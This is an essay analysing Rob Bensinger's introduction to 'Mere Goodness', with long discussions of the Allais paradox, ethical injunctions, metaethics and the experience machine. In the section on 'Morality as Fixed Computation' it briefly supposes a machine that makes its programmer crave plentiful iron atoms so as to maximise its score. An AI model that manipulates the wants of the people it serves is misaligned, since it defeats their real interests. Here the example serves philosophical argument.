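# Rob Bensinger's "Ends: An Introduction" and the questions about value it raises

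## What the essay says and what it was written for

*Ends: An Introduction* is a short essay on human values by Rob Bensinger, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies artificial intelligence. It appeared in March 2015 as the opening of *Mere Goodness*, the fifth of the six books in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a collection of blog posts by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay is loosely a work of moral philosophy. Bensinger explains what he takes the study of values to be, warns that people who try to write their values down have a bad record, and asks which outcomes are worth having and how one ought to reach them. He leaves any answers to the 35 essays by Yudkowsky that follow.

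### How the book came together

Bensinger joined MIRI in 2013 to help communicate its research and strategy, and MIRI lists value theory among his research interests. He drew the book from the Sequences, several hundred posts that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009 for two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Each "sequence" is a group of posts on one theme. Readers complained that the Sequences, despite their name, had no settled order.

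The e-book came out on 12 March 2015. MIRI's release note, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), presented it as a more accessible introduction to the ideas behind the institute and behind much of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Bensinger and other editors of LessWrong's wiki count 333 essays from the Sequences, arranged in twenty-six sequences lettered A to Z, with an introduction by Bensinger to each of the six books. The e-book is about 1,800 pages long. Bensinger told a reader that he wrote nearly all the new text, though MIRI staff and volunteers contributed ideas.

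Bensinger heavily edited the posts about ethics. MIRI's September 2013 plan, *Help us Optimize the Contents of the Sequences eBook*, listed "No change" for both the Metaethics and Fun Theory sequences. But by 3 March 2015, when he posted *Announcement: The Sequences eBook will be released in mid-March*, he had added 58 posts and removed 105 across the whole collection. He had reordered Metaethics and shortened it heavily. He had also dropped most of Fun Theory, where Yudkowsky tries to work out what an ideal future would be like to live in, and most of Ethical Injunctions, on rules a person should keep even when breaking them looks like a good idea. Two new sequences on ethics took their place.

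Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true, whereas a normative theory is a general account of what one ought to do or want. For example, it is a normative question whether you may lie to a dying man, and a metaethical one whether "may" there refers to some fact, and what kind. Bensinger gave no reason in the announcement for cutting this material, but Yudkowsky had already conceded that the metaethics posts failed as exposition. In October 2013, a post asking why people had apparently not understood them drew 231 comments, by the count on LessWrong's *Rationality A-Z (discussion & meta)*.

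The cut to Fun Theory is odder, because Bensinger's introduction to the shortened book still describes its question, which outcomes are actually valuable, as a recurring theme of the book. The question does recur in a general form, but only a handful of the Fun Theory posts remain, including "High Challenge" and "Serious Stories". Readers who expect much about the adventures and music of an ideal future after reading the introduction will be disappointed.

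### The argument

Bensinger begins by defining value theory broadly, as "the study of what people care about." This includes conventional morality, but also art, food, sex and friendship; you can value going to the movies with your friend Sam without that being a moral value. It also includes things people only wish they cared about, or would care about if they were wiser and better. Because it includes the latter, no survey of what people now want could settle the subject. Philosophers often use the term more narrowly, for the theory of what is good, and leave open whether the good depends on anyone's caring about it. Bensinger's definition suggests that it does.

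People presumably know what they care about, but Bensinger thinks the subject is still worth studying, first because people don't act as they wish they would. Their preferences conflict, they want to have different wants, and they lack the will or the attention to follow through. In terms of decision theory, he says, humans care about consequences, but not consistently enough to count as agents with utility functions.

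A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. An option's score is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome given that option, and a consistent agent always prefers the option with the higher score. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea has no utility function, because the number for tea would have to be higher than itself. The definition makes no assumption about what people want. The *Rationality Reading Group* (2016), an online group that worked through the book on LessWrong, wrote in its summary of one of Yudkowsky's essays that a utility function can range over anything, not just one's own experiences.

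Instrumental rationality is acting in the way that best achieves one's goals. According to Bensinger, when people say humans lack it, they mean that humans fail to act as they wish. He moves quickly between two different failings. The tea drinker has no consistent goal to achieve, while a smoker who wants to quit but lights up anyway has a clear goal and fails to achieve it.

The second reason is that people can be mistaken about what they want, which Bensinger distinguishes from failing to act on it. Someone who means to exercise but watches television instead is failing to act on what he wants. By contrast, a man might train for years because he believes he wants to be an athlete, then realize at forty that he wanted his father's approval. Willpower helps with the first problem but makes the second worse, since it gets a person faster to something he never wanted. A bad theory of your own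 values can therefore leave you worse off than no theory.

As evidence for the second gap, Bensinger notes that philosophers, psychologists and politicians disagree wildly about what we want, what we ought to want, and even what "ought" means, and that moral theorists have proposed many single principles that failed. This evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion, though an essay of a few pages can't be expected to settle the matter. Disagreement shows that most of the disputants are wrong only if they are all describing the same thing. If people want different things, each theorist could be right about himself and wrong only about everybody else. Bensinger doesn't address this possibility when he writes "we".

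Bensinger says a precise statement of goals would still be useful for designing safe autonomous AI, building institutions that work, choosing a charity, and deciding which virtues to cultivate. He warns that humanity's record "does not bode well" for anyone who tries to write one. He mentions AI only in this list and in the title of the book.

He then introduces the three sequences. "Fake Preferences" covers failed attempts at theories of value. "Value Theory" covers the obstacles to a new theory and some features one would want it to have. "Quantified Humanism" is about applying such theories to ordinary moral intuitions and decisions. The sequences have seven, seventeen and eleven essays respectively, according to the contents page of *Mere Goodness*. They don't fit his descriptions exactly. Three of the essays in "Fake Preferences" are about artificial minds, and one of these, according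 to the reading group's summary, warns would-be designers that they are predicting their machines' behavior by empathy. "Value Theory" contains what remains of the Metaethics sequence, including a post titled "Changing Your Metaethics," but Bensinger's introduction never uses the word "metaethics."

Bensinger calls the last of the three topics the most important. He thinks a normative theory is only as good as the conduct it leads to, so understanding your values better should help you fulfill them, and the theory should at least not get in the way. In practice, the question is often when to trust a snap judgment and when to overrule it. Our explicit models are sometimes so flimsy that vague impulses do better, but at other times a systematic approach works better. He gives no general rule for telling which, but advises studying examples and learning the warning signs. He kept this emphasis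 two months after the release, when he described the whole book in the wiki entry *Mere Goodness* (2015) as about the relationship between moral theory and moral practice.

Yudkowsky was thinking about practice at the same time. In his February 2015 preface to the collection, he describes five mistakes he made in writing the posts. The largest was that he treated the theory as the priority, not realizing that the hard part of learning his way of thinking was figuring out how to practice it. By "practice" he means rehearsal, as with a musical instrument, while Bensinger means conduct. The third mistake, paying too much attention to rational belief and too little to rational action, is closer to Bensinger's concern.

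Yudkowsky wrote the posts in 2009 or earlier, and Bensinger reordered them without rewriting much. So Bensinger's introduction promises practical help from posts that Yudkowsky thought offered too little of it. By his own account, Yudkowsky's second-largest mistake was choosing impressive, abstract problems as his examples. Even the supposedly practical sequence has two essays on the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that no utility function can reproduce, and ends with Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a being that predicts your decisions.

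### Where to go, and how to get there

The second half of the essay is about two questions. The first is "Where shall we go?", meaning which outcomes are valuable. Here Bensinger introduces fun theory and the debate over radically improving the human condition. He adds that a future we would value may not come about by itself, since value takes work to create and preserve.

"How shall we get there?" is about good ends and good means. Someone playing a game wants to enjoy playing, and wouldn't want to skip straight to the victory. Someone trying to save a family member's life may enjoy parts of the effort, but should give up the enjoyment if a less pleasant strategy has a much better chance of working. Things wanted for their own sake, such as playing the game, are usually called terminal values, and things wanted for what they lead to, such as the rescue plan, are called instrumental values.

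Put that way, the contrast between journey and destination is less deep than it looks, because a utility function that can range over anything can range over whole histories, and "we had a good game" can be part of the outcome. The harder problem is whether a good outcome can justify a wrongful act, such as stealing the drug that would save the relative. Bensinger seems to have this problem in mind when he asks about the moral relationship between actions and consequences, but both his examples are about how enjoyable the route is, and neither involves wrongdoing. Yudkowsky discusses the moral problem later in the book, in "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" and "Ethical Injunctions."

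Bensinger does commit to the claim that, in many cases, our values are concentrated in the outcomes of our actions, and especially in what happens to the parts of the world "that can love and hurt and want." He then asks how abstract theories compare with vivid feelings in those cases, admits that this is hard to answer, and turns to a preliminary question about what we are building into the concept of "valuable" before the inquiry starts. That is a good question to ask about his own first sentence, which made value a matter of what people care about. He stops there, without defending a theory of value or arguing that any particular theory is false.

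### Readers and editions

Early readers liked Bensinger's introductions as a group. Under his March announcement, one commenter who had read all of them in draft said he was much happier recommending the new book than the old Sequences, and another said that they "help tie the book together very well." Both commenters already admired the material. After the release, another reader objected that the preface and introductions seemed to be written for returning readers, and Bensinger agreed that the first introduction needed a better hook.

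Almost nothing has been written about this introduction. In February 2026 it had 20 points and no comments on LessWrong's *Human Values* topic page. "Value is Fragile," one of the essays it introduces, had 182 points and 109 comments on the same page. Bensinger's introduction to the whole collection had 55 points and 10 comments. Yudkowsky's preface had 879 points, though much of that came from the years it spent at the top of the site's front page for visitors who weren't logged in. These figures are weak evidence of what readers thought, because most of them probably read the essay in the e-book, where they couldn't vote on it.

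When the reading group reached *Mere Goodness* in early 2016, it assigned the essay (pages 1321 to 1325) along with the first sequence. The organizer's post summarized all seven of Yudkowsky's essays in that sequence but listed the introduction only by title. The comments were about the summaries.

*Mere Goodness* doesn't seem to have been printed. In March 2015 MIRI promised print versions of all six books "in the coming months." It released the first two in December 2018, and its *Announcing a new edition of "Rationality: From AI to Zombies"* (2018) promised the other four over the coming months. A reader was still asking about them in September 2023, according to LessWrong's list of posts on its printed books, and in September 2026 MIRI's page for the series still listed only the first two as in print. An audio version of the whole collection, more than 51 hours long, has been available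 since November 2015, according to *Audio version of Rationality: From AI to Zombies out of beta*, by its publisher, Castify. The 2018 revisions made the text friendlier to newcomers and less faithful to the original posts, but they covered only the first two books, so today's readers of *Mere Goodness* are reading the 2015 edition.

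## When to follow a moral theory and when to trust a feeling

Bensinger thinks there is "no catch-all answer" to when a snap judgment deserves trust, so the examples matter a lot, and most of them are in the last sequence, *Quantified Humanism*. In its first six essays, Yudkowsky argues that feelings handle quantities badly. In the next two, he warns against acting on certain calculations.

### Where feelings lose count

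In *Scope Insensitivity*, Yudkowsky describes a study in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups were told that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were at risk, and they offered $80, $78 and $88 respectively. The amount offered per bird therefore fell from 4 cents in the first group to about 0.04 cents in the last.

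One explanation is that people picture the same exhausted bird soaked in oil, however many birds are at stake, and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. Another is that they are buying a sense of having done their duty. In that case they haven't misjudged the value of 200,000 birds, because they weren't paying to save a particular number of birds.

A commenter on the essay objected that someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans can't be expected to pay $1 million to save 100,000, because he doesn't have $1 million. This is a good reason for payments not to grow in proportion, but it doesn't explain why they hardly grew at all, since $88 is far below most people's limit. A better objection is that each group saw only one number, so nobody in the study contradicted himself.

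Yudkowsky has a stronger case in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, where he quotes the psychologist Paul Slovic on an Israeli experiment. Researchers asked people to contribute to a costly treatment, either for eight sick children or for one of the eight, with the same target amount. People gave far more for the one child. Tight budgets can't explain this, since the same money would have helped seven more children.

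*Feeling Moral* presents a choice between saving 400 people for certain and taking a gamble with a 90% chance of saving 500 people and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain 400. Yudkowsky calls this foolish, because the gamble saves 450 people on average. He then describes the same options in terms of deaths. Either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 people do. When the options are described this way, most people choose the gamble.

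The lives at stake are identical, so the wording must be affecting the choice. But the reversal doesn't show which answer to keep. Someone who takes the certain 400 under both descriptions is consistent. To show that she is wrong, Yudkowsky must also assume that each additional life counts as much as the first, and that a 90% chance of saving 500 people is worth nine-tenths as much as saving them for certain.

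Some philosophers reject even the idea that we must save the larger group. John Taurek argued that when you can rescue either a few people or many, you may save either group. Sung replies in *Never Just Save the Few* that even someone almost completely persuaded by such arguments ought not to just save the few.

*On expected utility, part 2*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to derive the premise about probability from gambles people already like. Suppose you would give up saving one person for certain for a coin flip that saves five on heads, and give up saving five for certain for a coin flip that saves fifteen. Then you could make the first trade and, if the coin lands heads, make the second before the five are saved. So it seems you should trade one certain rescue for a 25% chance of saving fifteen people, even though you will probably save nobody. The argument assumes that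 you should judge a whole plan in advance as you would judge each step on reaching it, which is the assumption at issue in the Allais paradox.

### The Allais paradox

The economist Maurice Allais published his paradox in 1953. In *The Allais Paradox*, Yudkowsky changes the sums to simplify the arithmetic. A losing gamble pays nothing.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000 |
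| Choice 2 | 34% chance of $24,000 | 33% chance of $27,000 |

Most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. As Yudkowsky explains in *Allais Malaise*, either preference is fine by itself, but the combination is a problem. Someone who needs $24,000 for a lifesaving operation should take A both times, and someone with a million dollars in the bank should take B both times.

Let u(0), u(24) and u(27) be the utilities of winning nothing, $24,000 and $27,000. If you prefer 1A and have a utility function, then:

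u(24) > (33/34) × u(27) + (1/34) × u(0)

Multiply both sides by 0.34:

0.34 × u(24) > 0.33 × u(27) + 0.01 × u(0)

Then add 0.66 × u(0) to both sides:

0.34 × u(24) + 0.66 × u(0) > 0.33 × u(27) + 0.67 × u(0)

The left side is now the score of 2A and the right side is the score of 2B. So anyone who prefers 1A must also prefer 2A. The proof works for any three utilities, so it holds even if the last $3,000 matters very little.

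The common choices violate a rule that decision theorists call the independence axiom. If you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as the rest of the gamble is the same. Choice 2 is just a 34% chance of playing choice 1.

The algebra assumes that winning nothing is equally bad in every gamble. But someone who turns down a certain $24,000 and ends up with nothing may regret it for years, while someone who loses a long shot hardly minds. If "nothing, with regret" counts as a separate outcome, a utility function can fit the common choices. A review of philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three responses to the paradox: redescribing the outcomes this way, calling the choices irrational, and rejecting expected utility theory. Redescription is reasonable when the regret is real. But with enough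 freedom to redescribe outcomes, you can make a utility function fit any choices, so finding one that fits is trivial.

Yudkowsky also argues that the inconsistency costs money. In his example, he rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game ends unless it shows 34 or less. At 12:05 a switch determines the prize: setting A pays $24,000, and setting B gives a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The switch starts at A. Before noon you face choice 2, so you pay a penny to move it to B. Suppose the die shows 12. Now you face choice 1, so you pay another penny to move the switch back to A, and you have spent two cents to leave it where it started.

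### A defense of the common choices

Buchak thinks the common choices can be rational and that the theory should change. In ordinary expected utility theory, only utilities and probabilities matter. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) adds the person's attitude to risk, as a function r that turns each probability into a weight. When losing has a utility of 0, a gamble with probability p of winning a prize is worth r(p) times the prize's utility. The weight rises from 0 for an impossible prize to 1 for a certain one. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, so its curve gets steeper as p rises, the person cares more about how things go in the worse cases.

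To see how this could fit Yudkowsky's gambles, let r(p) = p/(2 − p), and let $24,000 have a utility of 1 and $27,000 a utility of 1.05. This example is ours, not Buchak's.

| Gamble | Chance | Weight | Utility of prize | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1B | 33/34 | 0.9429 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| 2A | 0.34 | 0.2048 | 1 | 0.2048 |
| 2B | 0.33 | 0.1976 | 1.05 | 0.2075 |

So 1A beats 1B, and 2B beats 2A. Someone with the same utilities who took probabilities at face value would choose B both times.

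These weights allow the common choices only if the utility of $27,000 is between about 1.037 and 1.061, which is a fairly narrow range. Some cautious weightings don't allow those choices whatever the utilities are. One is r(p) = p², which Buchak (2017) uses for Allais's original gambles in *Replies to Commentators*. It fails on Yudkowsky's version because the ratio of 33/34 to 1 equals the ratio of 0.33 to 0.34, and the ratios stay equal after squaring. Yudkowsky thought changing the numbers left the essential problem alone, but the change makes the common choices harder for Buchak to defend.

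They disagree about whether the last step to certainty can count for more than a step of the same size elsewhere. In a comment under his follow-up post, *Zut Allais!*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that for this purpose the distance from 0.33 to 0.34 is the same as from 0.99 to nearly 1. A convex weighting makes the second step bigger.

Buchak has some evidence that people endorse the reasoning behind their choices. In a 1968 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, subjects made the choices and then picked which of two written arguments they found more logical. About 40% had made the Allais choices, but 80% picked the argument for them. In a second experiment, with less numerical descriptions, 50% picked that argument. Buchak adds that people tend to keep these preferences after hearing the case against them, but don't tend to keep circular preferences after hearing the case against those.

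The philosopher James Joyce, a critic of Buchak, thinks people overweight losses and let the wording of a problem decide what counts as a loss. Buchak agrees that this would be irrational and that it explains some of the choices. She cites a small study by Oliver (2003) that used health outcomes instead of money. Fourteen of 38 subjects made the Allais choices. Of the seven who gave reasons for both choices, two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three gave a mixture. Seven people can't settle much, but people seem to make the same choices for different reasons, some better than others.

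Buchak answers a charge like the one about the lost pennies by pointing out that a sensible person looks ahead and doesn't treat each bet as the last. In Yudkowsky's game, such a person would foresee that he was going to switch back to A, so he wouldn't pay the first penny. He would then be stuck with A, though before noon he preferred B. Or he could move the switch to B and resolve to leave it there, but after the roll he would have to turn down a guaranteed $24,000 that he now prefers. So he can avoid being exploited, but only by acting against his preference either before noon or after the roll.

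Trading in a circle isn't always a loss. A commenter in the *Rationality Reading Group* imagined trading a convertible for an SUV, the SUV for a Harley, and the Harley for the original convertible, losing $10 each time. He would be $30 poorer, but he'd have enjoyed driving three different vehicles.

### Inconsistency and weakness of will

The Allais choices also pose a problem for Bensinger's claim that instrumental irrationality is failing to act as we wish. Someone who picks 1A and 2B does as she wishes both times, so if she is irrational, the fault is in her preferences. A smoker who fails to quit, by contrast, may have rational preferences and only fail to act on them.

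The remedies are different too. The Allais chooser may need a theory to work out which preference to give up, and willpower won't help. The smoker already knows what to do, so a better theory of value is no use to him. Bensinger lists conflicting preferences and lack of will separately just before he treats them as the same problem, so he probably merged them by accident while trying to be brief. The distinction matters because he wants theory to improve practice, and theory can only do that for some failures.

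### Where theories go wrong

Yudkowsky is enthusiastic about arithmetic, but not about simple theories of what to add up. In *Fake Utility Functions* he describes people who believe they have found the one principle from which all other values follow, often as a goal for a superintelligent machine. One of them proposes that the machine should maximize complexity and, when asked about a mother's love for her children, replies that the machine will encourage it because family relationships are complex.

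Yudkowsky finds two faults with this reply. First, a machine that pursued complexity for its own sake wouldn't stop at families; it would look for something more complex. Second, if complexity were all that mattered, the man should say that a mother's love is good only because it is complex, and that simpler love would be worth less. Instead he recommends complexity because it leads to love, which shows that he already valued love. His other values affect which consequences of the principle he notices.

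This explains why a bad principle can seem to fit all our judgments. It doesn't prove that every single-principle theory is false, because a theorist could sincerely accept the ugly consequences. Nor is it an argument against utility functions, which can have as many terms as you like. Yudkowsky relies on this to combine his two positions. He trusts intuition a good deal about which goals to pursue and much less about how to achieve them, so he will listen to someone who says that music matters in complicated ways, but "when lives are at stake" he multiplies. The division is less clear than he suggests, because someone who chooses the certain 400 may care about avoiding the worst outcome for its own sake.

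His more serious warning is about the person doing the multiplying. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argues that people evolved to seek power while sincerely believing that they seek it for everyone's good. Suppose, with invented figures, that seizing power would help the group in 10 cases out of 1,000. An ambitious man recognizes all 10, but he also sees a benefit in 99 of the other 990. When seizing power looks right to him, he is therefore wrong in 99 cases out of 109, or about nine times in ten. He would do better with a rule against seizing power, even though he would miss the 10 cases in which it would help.

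Yudkowsky argues in *Ethical Injunctions* that a person can't reliably correct for bias and calculate again, because the same corrupted mind would make the correction. He adds that some acts, like deceiving yourself, occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons that weren't in the calculation. As evidence, he reports that people who try to talk themselves out of their ethics always move toward leniency. That is plausible, but people who decide to be stricter don't need to argue for permission, so Yudkowsky would be less likely to hear from them.

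Yudkowsky doesn't make the rules absolute. One of his examples is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, but he then tells the story of Knut Haukelid, who sabotaged a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for the German nuclear program. A watchman found the saboteurs and let them stay, believing they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning him but decided that a warning might endanger the mission. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank, and Yudkowsky writes that he "can't say a word against it."

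### Actions and consequences

These essays contain an answer to Bensinger's question about how actions and consequences are morally related. Yudkowsky thinks that consequences ultimately determine what is right, but that in certain kinds of cases people judge them too poorly to act on their own estimates. He calls this consequentialist reasoning "at one meta-level up."

The standard test case is a runaway train that will kill five people unless you push an innocent person into its path. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't push, but he thinks a well-designed AI without the human tendency to be corrupted by power might be right to, if there really were no third option.

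A non-consequentialist in the tradition of Immanuel Kant would say that the AI must not push either, however good its estimates, because it would be using a person merely as a means to save the others. Humans who held either position would act in much the same way, but for different reasons. For Yudkowsky, the reason not to push is a defect in you, while most people would say it is what you'd be doing to the victim. That counts against his account as a description of ordinary morality, though he could reply that people are mistaken about what their morality is based on.

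He also has a reason for rules that doesn't depend on bias. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ethical Injunction* describes a murderer who confesses to a priest only because he expects the priest to keep it secret. If priests made exceptions for murder, murderers wouldn't confess, and priests would lose the chance to do good by testifying. Even an unbiased consequentialist could therefore have reason to keep the secret.

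### Adjusting both sides

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a method of adjusting moral principles and judgments to each other until they agree, and calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. You start with judgments you are confident in, look for principles that explain them, and revise whichever is less credible when they conflict. In the wide version, which comes from John Rawls, you also consider rival principles and the arguments for them.

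This is the established position closest to Bensinger's, though he mainly asks what to act on, while the method is mainly about what to believe. Yudkowsky gives a version of it in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, where he describes morality as a project of "renormalizing intuition." Some of our intuitions are about particular cases, and others are about how to resolve conflicts between intuitions. He says that if you delete them all, you are left with a rock.

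The method has some formal support. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Beisbart, Betz and Brun built a computer model of it and found that mutual adjustment can improve a person's commitments. But two people who use it may still disagree. Yudkowsky resolves the conflict between the Allais choices and the independence axiom by giving up the choices, while Buchak gives up the axiom, and each ends with a consistent view. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander complains more generally, in Slate Star Codex's *Whose Utilitarianism?* (2013), that a theory that perfectly fitted his own moral intuitions would be nice to have but personal, with no way to judge a dispute with someone whose intuitions differed.

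### Finding the fault

Psychology can help with some of these conflicts. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, an article on an introductory website about utilitarianism, concludes that the science of morality can't show that the theory is correct, but can cast doubt on some intuitive arguments against it. A feeling is suspect when it depends on something the person herself considers irrelevant, such as whether the question mentions lives saved or lives lost. It's also suspect when it favors her own interests.

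A theory is suspect when its supporters defend it by pointing to the goods it was supposed to explain, as when they defend complexity by pointing to motherly love. The numbers used in a theory may also be worthless. According to the *Rationality Reading Group's* summary of another essay in the sequence, someone who has no numerical procedure for producing probabilities is probably better off using ordinary judgment. If a judgment still seems right after fair consideration of the argument against it, that is some evidence for the judgment, though prejudices can also persist after fair consideration.

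In the Allais case, you could test each person who chose 1A by asking her to imagine that she already has the $27,000 and must either give back $3,000 or accept a 1/34 chance of losing all of it. The final amounts and probabilities are the same as in choice 1. If she now gambles, her caution came from the wording, and Yudkowsky is right about her. If she gives back the $3,000, she may really care about the worst case, and telling her to multiply doesn't address that concern.

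## What makes an outcome valuable

Someone could have consistent preferences and still spend his life collecting bottle caps. Whether he has made a mistake depends on what "valuable" means, a question Bensinger raises at the end of his introduction and leaves open.

### What people care about and what is good

*Value Theory* (2008), Mark Schroeder's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes three uses of the term "value theory." The broadest covers every branch of philosophy that evaluates anything, from ethics to aesthetics. The narrowest, also known as axiology, covers which things are good and how good they are. Schroeder prefers a use in between, which covers theoretical questions about all kinds of goodness, such as how "pleasure is good" relates to "that is a good knife."

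All of these theories start from what is good, whereas Bensinger starts from what people care about. By itself, that would make value theory a branch of psychology. He brings ethics back in by including what we would care about "if we were wiser and better people." As a definition of value, this is circular, because we need to know what is good before we can tell who is better. "Wiser" avoids the circularity if it only means better informed, but plenty of well-informed people are cruel.

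A moral realist thinks some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants. On this view, torture would be bad even if everyone knew all the facts and enjoyed it. This fits the way people argue, because someone who condemns slavery in ancient Athens isn't predicting that better-informed Athenians would have disliked it. But the realist has to explain how anyone finds out what is good or bad. John Stuart Mill valued knowledge for what it leads to, while G.E. Moore thought it good in itself, and we couldn't find out which of them was right by polling people.

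The fitting-attitude account is also an intermediate view, on which being good is being what people ought to desire. Bensinger could adopt it, since it keeps value tied to caring. But it depends heavily on what "ought" means, and he has already complained that philosophers can't agree on that.

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, John Wentworth (2025) argues that a person's values are different from goodness. He says you can find your values by imagining things and noticing which ones produce longing. His own include a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work. Goodness, in his account, is whatever people tell each other to value. Some of these messages, like "don't steal," help everyone get what they want, while others mostly make children easier to manage. For example, a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality hears the message but usually stays attracted to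 men, and ends up ashamed.

That example is awkward for Bensinger, who counts the things we wish we cared about as part of what makes an outcome valuable. The man may sincerely wish he were attracted to women, but only because he has absorbed his neighbors' opinion.

Wentworth's account of goodness is weaker. Where people learned a word doesn't settle what it refers to. Children hear about atoms from teachers too, but atoms aren't whatever teachers say they are. His account of values also has trouble with ordinary cases. One commenter firmly believes in helping sick friends, but feels only annoyance when imagining the trip to the grocery store. Another asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals. Wentworth replied that the sadist has practical reasons to stop, because he probably wants to keep his friends, but that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, those humans should,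 by their own values, do a lot of it. Realists will take this conclusion as a refutation of his account. Wentworth thinks people resist it because they want their own values to be universal.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky wants to avoid both positions. In his 2008 parable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, a species cares above all about making heaps of the correct size, but nobody can say what makes a size correct. A great leader once declared 91 correct, and later generations scattered his heaps. Two countries fought a nuclear war over 1,957. It ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, and even those who had defended 1,957 conceded.

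In the story, a heap is correct when its number of pebbles is prime. A heap of 1,957 is incorrect because, as the philosopher found, 1,957 is 19 × 103, and a heap of 91 is incorrect because 91 is 7 × 13. Some cynics, the Heap Relativists, say that nothing makes 91 really incorrect and that opinions about heaps merely drift. They are wrong, because 91 was not prime even when the leader praised it.

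The majority is also wrong to assume that because smarter creatures have always built correct heaps, any sufficiently intelligent machine will too. An intelligent mind can recognize an objective fact without being motivated to act on it. A commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* points out that you can see that 8 is incorrect, but you won't devote your life to building prime-numbered heaps.

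*Morality as Fixed Computation*, from the same month, applies this to humans. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that, in Yudkowsky's view, "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejects this summary. He imagines a machine that scores outcomes by how much its programmer wants them, so that 20 units of something he weakly wants score 20, and 30 units of something he strongly wants score 60. If the first thing is hard to get, the machine scores highest by making the programmer crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying it. The programmer gets what he wants, but nobody considering this future in advance would call it good.

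Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When you press 2 + 3, an ordinary calculator is meant to compute the sum. The other is meant to compute what it will itself display, so any answer it gives is correct. He thinks we are like the ordinary calculator, and that "right" stands for a fixed and very long question, beginning with something like how to save my people from harm and how we can all have more fun. We can't write the question out, and we may answer it badly, but wanting something doesn't make it the answer.

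This is Yudkowsky's reply to the charge of relativism. If a drug made everyone enjoy cruelty, cruelty would still be wrong, because the drug would change which question people ask, not the answer to the question we ask now. The reply rebuts the view that anything anyone wants is right. It doesn't satisfy a realist, because the Pebblesorters ask a different question, and Yudkowsky has no argument that should persuade them to ask ours instead.

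Disagreement among humans is a bigger problem for him. If two people are asking slightly different questions, they could argue about abortion for years without either being mistaken. He also accepts that a moral argument can change our deepest values, so he needs to distinguish an argument that helps us see the answer from one that changes the question we are asking. Persuasiveness alone can't distinguish them, because the iron-atom machine could presumably be very persuasive.

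Ord's summary is also easier to repair than Yudkowsky suggests. It could say that I should do what I, *as I am now*, would try to do if fully informed. Drugging me tomorrow would then not change what I should do. The repaired version is close to Bensinger's phrase about being wiser. The remaining dispute is over what explains what I should do. For Yudkowsky, I should pull my friend out of the river because she will otherwise drown, and what a better-informed version of me would do is at most evidence that I should.

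### Pleasure and everything else

Bensinger mentions a debate over whether the best long-term future would be based on pleasure alone or on a broader kind of well-being. Philosophers call those who accept a single basic value monists and those who accept several pluralists. Monists ask why pleasure and knowledge should both be valuable, and suspect that any answer will appeal to a single value that explains both. Pluralists reply that every theory has to leave its basic values unexplained, whether it has one or five.

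Yudkowsky is a pluralist about value. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take them, and each man was surprised by the other. Yudkowsky grants that the things we choose tend to make us happy. But for all value to reduce to happiness, happiness must be the *only* thing we want from them, and that is much harder to show.

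Bensinger sees no value in a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures in a locked room where nobody will ever see them. For him, the value of discovery requires both a real discovery and someone to enjoy it. He also cares whether people reached a happy state by their own efforts or because someone was secretly steering them, even if they could never tell.

So far this only shows that Yudkowsky has these values and that they are consistent with each other. The usual argument that everyone should agree with him is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, which would give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life and make you forget that you had plugged in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a 2014 study by Dan Weijers found that 84% of participants refused an earlier version of the offer. Those participants were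 refusing a better life if only pleasure matters to how well a life goes.

Many of those who refused the machine were answering some other question. About a third of them worried about things the story rules out, such as the machine breaking down. Others mentioned their duties to family, which a hedonist can also care about, since families have pleasures and pains too. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, tells people that their present life is the simulation, asks if they want to leave, and argues that attachment to the status quo also helps explain the usual refusals. Weijers tried to reduce this bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine, and this time 55% chose pleasure.

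These results mean that the experience machine can't serve as a quick refutation of hedonism, but they give hedonism little support. Hedonism is true only if contact with reality has no value in itself, and a nearly even split is about what you'd expect from people who value both pleasure and reality but disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

Yudkowsky's pills may make the case against hedonism less clear, though he thinks they make it clearer. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that changes how you feel but not what you perceive, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Stock's pill sounds more like their pill than like the machine.

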